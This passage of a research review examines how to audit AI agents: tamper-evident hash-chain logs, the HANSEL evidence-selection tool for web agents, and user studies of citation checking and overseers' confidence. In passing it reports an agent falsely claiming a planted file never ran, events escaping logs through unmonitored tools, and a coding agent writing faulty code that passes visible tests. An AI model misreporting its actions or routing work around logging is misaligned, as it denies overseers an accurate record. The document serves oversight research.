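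Hash chains can also allow private data to be deleted. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that makes old content unrecoverable but keeps its hash and the decision that followed, so the chain remains valid. An auditor can still confirm that the decision was made and when, but can no longer read the evidence to judge whether it justified the decision.

#### False and missing entries

A hash chain protects an entry only from the moment the software writes it. If the test software wrongly records that no tests failed, the chain will preserve the false result and every hash will match. The same would happen if a log accepted the agent's report, that the planted file had never run, as a record of events.

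A hash chain doesn't show that an event is missing if the event never reached the log. If an agent runs tests through a tool that the logging software doesn't monitor, the log goes directly from the edit to the final report, and its hashes are still valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that protects the events it receives with hash chains and outside anchors. The system can't guarantee that it receives every event, and the paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

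To look for missing events, an auditor needs a second source, such as the operating system's list of started programs or the records of an outside service. In the study with the planted file, independent logs of this kind contradicted the agent's account.

### Support, influence and tamper evidence in one record

In a June 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues found that existing systems mostly provide separate parts of such a record. Systems that check whether evidence supports a claim usually work with retrieved documents and final answers, and don't cover tool calls or an agent's memory. Security systems follow untrusted information into tool calls but often don't check whether evidence supports the agent's claims. Logging systems capture many kinds of events but have no reported protection against tampering. None of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from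 evidence to final action and recovery from errors.

The survey lists only each system's main purpose, so it shows that few systems combine these functions, not that none does. It also covers only a selection of works found by following citations. The tamper-evident logs described above show that the technology exists, but a valid hash doesn't show that a record supports a claim. LEDGER connects claims to their support, but its paper describes no protection against later changes to the record. Storing LEDGER's transcript in an anchored hash chain would protect the transcript, but the "supports" edges would still be a model's judgement.

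Neither part would establish influence. Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and spending the remaining effort on the ability to replay runs and on clear rules for judging support. In the air-quality session, an auditor could restore the run to just before the agent read the hourly table, change the table's peak from 19:00 to 08:00 and let the agent continue. If the agent reports 08:00 in repeated runs, but 19:00 when the table is unchanged, the table influenced the claim. The auditor can run this test only if someone kept the same model version, the inputs and the original tools.

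## Whether people can use the evidence: checking web agents

A complete, tamper-evident record is of little use to a reviewer who can't find the relevant part or never opens it. Web agents are a good test case because they do everyday tasks such as comparing prices, and ordinary people can judge the answers. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and lets the user work with them.

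### How much of a run matters

Zhang and colleagues first examined 96 recorded runs from two benchmarks of everyday web tasks. Two researchers labelled a step as evidence if someone would need it to trace or verify how the agent reached its answer. Search terms, filters and facts on a page counted as evidence, but loading a homepage or following a plan the agent later dropped did not. The researchers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.80 for steps and 0.88 for pages.

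The average run had 12.3 steps across 5.2 pages, but only 3.1 steps and 2.2 pages were evidence. LEDGER's graph covers the whole run, whereas HANSEL leaves most of it out.

### Why a link is not enough

In one run, the user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on Apartments.com. The agent set the student filter and sorted the results by price, but searched Highland Park, Michigan, instead of Detroit. A link alone may open the site's default page, without the agent's search terms, filter or sorting. The user would then have to rebuild the search and might never notice the wrong location.

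HANSEL restores the page in five steps:

1. Software converts the log into a standard list of steps, each with the agent's observation, reasoning, action and web address.
2. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page.
3. GPT-5.4 receives the question, the agent's answer and the list of pages. It selects the evidence pages and quotes the snippets that matter.
4. HANSEL opens each selected page in a built-in browser and repeats the agent's typing, clicking and scrolling there. This brings back the search terms, filters and scroll position.
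5. It highlights the snippets in red.

The user can then change Highland Park to Detroit and get the right list, with the filter and sorting still in place.

This correction is possible because the pages are live, but for the same reason a later audit would still need stored snapshots.

### What the selection leaves out

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's selection with the researchers' labels. Of the pages it selected, 80.2% were evidence (precision), and it found 86.3% of all the evidence pages (recall). It selected 227 pages and the researchers had labelled 211, so the approximate counts are:

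- Correctly selected: 0.802 × 227 ≈ 182
- Selected but not evidence: 227 − 182 = 45
- Missed: 211 − 182 = 29

The extra pages only waste time. A missed page is more serious, because nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. Suppose a run has two evidence pages and GPT-5.4 has an independent 86.3% chance of finding each. The chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.863² ≈ 26%

An auditor who sees only the selection would then lack a necessary page in about a quarter of such runs. Some gaps are easy to notice, such as a missing ticket price when the answer compares a museum membership with daily tickets. But if the selection for the apartment search contained only the chosen listing, the rent would match the answer, and the auditor would not see which other apartments the agent had compared it with.

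The selection shows how the agent reached its answer, but even perfect recall would not reveal contrary evidence that the agent ignored. The researchers exclude information that did not contribute to the answer from their labels, and they prompt GPT-5.4 to drop abandoned branches. If the agent saw a cheaper apartment in a search it later abandoned, leaving out that page would count as correct.

The full log would still contain the abandoned search, and HANSEL users can open it, but participants in the tool's user study seldom did. In trials that ended with a correct answer, they turned to the log five times in 46 trials with HANSEL, compared with 33 times in 42 without it. A convenient selection of evidence can therefore draw attention away from the full log, which would show what the selection left out.

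An empty selection can be a sign that the agent answered from memory. One agent had to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, and it wrote in its reasoning that it was answering from "domain knowledge". HANSEL showed no evidence page for that answer. But GPT-5.4 could also return an empty selection by mistake, so the auditor should check the log before concluding that the agent relied on memory.

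### The study with 14 participants

Zhang and colleagues recruited 14 people through a large research university and gave each eight tasks. One was to work out how much a family would save with a museum membership, and another was to find the latest Reddit posts about a film character. For each task, participants read an agent's answer and had five minutes to submit their own final answer. The agent was right on four tasks and wrong on four.

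Participants alternated between HANSEL and a baseline that showed the agent's answer with links to its sources. Half started with HANSEL and half with the baseline, so each task appeared in both conditions. Both conditions included the step-by-step log, and participants could also search the web themselves.

| Measure | Baseline | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
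| Correct when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Average time on correctly completed tasks | 167.7 seconds | 130.4 seconds |
| Perceived effort on correctly completed tasks (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Confidence in the final answer (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The differences in time, effort and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. It amounted to four answers, so HANSEL may have had no effect on accuracy.

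The times in the table come only from the 88 trials with a correct final answer. Excluding failed trials could make a tool look faster than it is if it caused people to fail the slow tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with all 112 trials, and the estimated time saving was almost the same (45 seconds, compared with 43), so the exclusion doesn't explain the result.

However, the analysis of all trials also counts time saved when someone quickly accepts a wrong answer. Neither analysis separates tasks the agent got right from tasks it got wrong, so it is unclear whether HANSEL helps people find errors faster or mainly helps them confirm correct answers. There is no similar analysis of the effort ratings across all trials.

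The rise in confidence is a concern because participants still submitted a wrong answer in 9 of the 28 HANSEL trials in which the agent was wrong. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not that the actions were correct. Everyday users might check even less carefully, since these participants were told to submit correct answers and a researcher was watching them.

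### How often people open citations

People rarely open the evidence. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of users who sometimes saw AI Overviews, Google's AI-written summaries of search results. Only 1% of visits to pages with an overview led to a click on one of its cited sources. Users clicked on ordinary results in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The study was observational, so the kinds of searches that produce overviews may explain part of that difference.

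Rates of checking were higher in experiments but still low. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and a check meant only hovering over a citation to see its address. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, a small study of nine chat systems, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge whether answers were accurate. Rates were highest with ChatGPT, where the students hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%.

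### Citations and trust

Citations can raise trust in an answer even if nobody opens them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 4,927 people in the United States to different versions of AI search results on public issues. Adding reference links increased trust, and broken or invented links increased it as much as valid ones.

Ding and colleagues also found that citations raised trust, even when they came from other people's questions, but these random citations raised it less than relevant ones. Perhaps the results differ because a web address from an unrelated question is easier to recognise as wrong than an invented link on the right subject.

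Participants in the chatbot experiment trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. Ding and colleagues favour the explanation that people are more likely to check answers they already doubt, so the result doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Answers with random citations that people had checked scored 7.55 out of 10 for trust, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Irrelevant citations may therefore lose their benefit once someone looks at them.

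In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of more detailed evidence. Their interface splits an answer into claims, matches them with claims in the source papers and lists relevant claims that the answer omitted. They had 26 NASA researchers edit AI-written drafts, once with this interface and once with ordinary source links. Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22), but they kept about as much of the draft's wording (0.75 and 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no edits). The wording measure does not show whether they corrected the right things. They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

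### More to read, or something to try

These results support a wider objection that adding an explanation gives people reasons to accept an answer whether or not it is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a model that was wrong half the time. Explanations made them more likely to agree with the model's answers, right or wrong, while sources made them less likely to agree with the wrong ones.

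An earlier part of that study shows how a source can help. ChatGPT answered a question about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board but assumed the wrong board size, a mistake that an explanation of the arithmetic would not have exposed. One participant accepted the answer at first, then checked the sources and corrected it.

But linking explanations to evidence does not always help people catch errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and links each one to highlighted screenshots and log entries. Twelve people judged web agents' answers using both this interface and a plain log. They were right in 37 of 48 cases with the interface and 35 of 48 with the log.

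The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain came entirely from correct answers, two of which they rejected when using the log. They recognised errors faster with the new interface (230 seconds versus 271), but were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.82 out of 7 versus 3.64). The new interface may have contributed to this confidence by showing green ticks on requirements wherever the agent's log reported success, even if the log was wrong.

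In an earlier test of other designs, some participants said they accepted a wrong answer because supporting evidence was present. Participants also had trouble with omissions. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the problem lies in treating verification as reading. A user who changes the location to Detroit gets a new result that doesn't depend on the agent's account. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. In the study, 125 people checked worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and most of the solutions contained a planted error. People detected 73.5% of errors in plain text and 80.6% to 85.6% in three interactive formats, which let them step through the solution or see it as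 a diagram. They were also slightly faster with the interactive formats.

Those solutions contained everything a reader needed to find the error. With a web agent, the decisive page may be missing from the display, and presenting the other pages better won't reveal it. The interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested was also partly interactive, with links to the live websites, yet people missed just as many errors.

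HANSEL can't settle the dispute because it differs from its baseline in several ways: it selects pages, highlights text, restores filters and lets users interact with the result. Comparing it with highlighted screenshots of the same pages would show how much the interaction adds. For web agents, the evidence so far supports using interactive checking to save time, but not to catch more errors.

### The human cost of checking

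At the average times in the HANSEL study, checking 100 answers would take 3.6 hours with the tool and 4.7 hours without it. Suppose that five of the 100 answers are wrong and that people correct them at the rates in the study:

| | Errors corrected | Hours per corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 × 0.607 ≈ 3.0 | 4.7 / 3.0 ≈ 1.6 |
| HANSEL | 5 × 0.679 ≈ 3.4 | 3.6 / 3.4 ≈ 1.1 |

Even with HANSEL, each corrected error would cost more than an hour of a person's time, mostly spent confirming correct answers.

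Checking can take much longer when the work is more complex. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code which still passed the visible tests. Participants missed 43 of 71 defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code.

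People may also become less watchful when most of the work is correct. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These numbers are small, but the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. In the HANSEL study, half of the agent's answers were wrong. If only five in 100 were wrong, people would probably correct a smaller share of them than the share used in the table.
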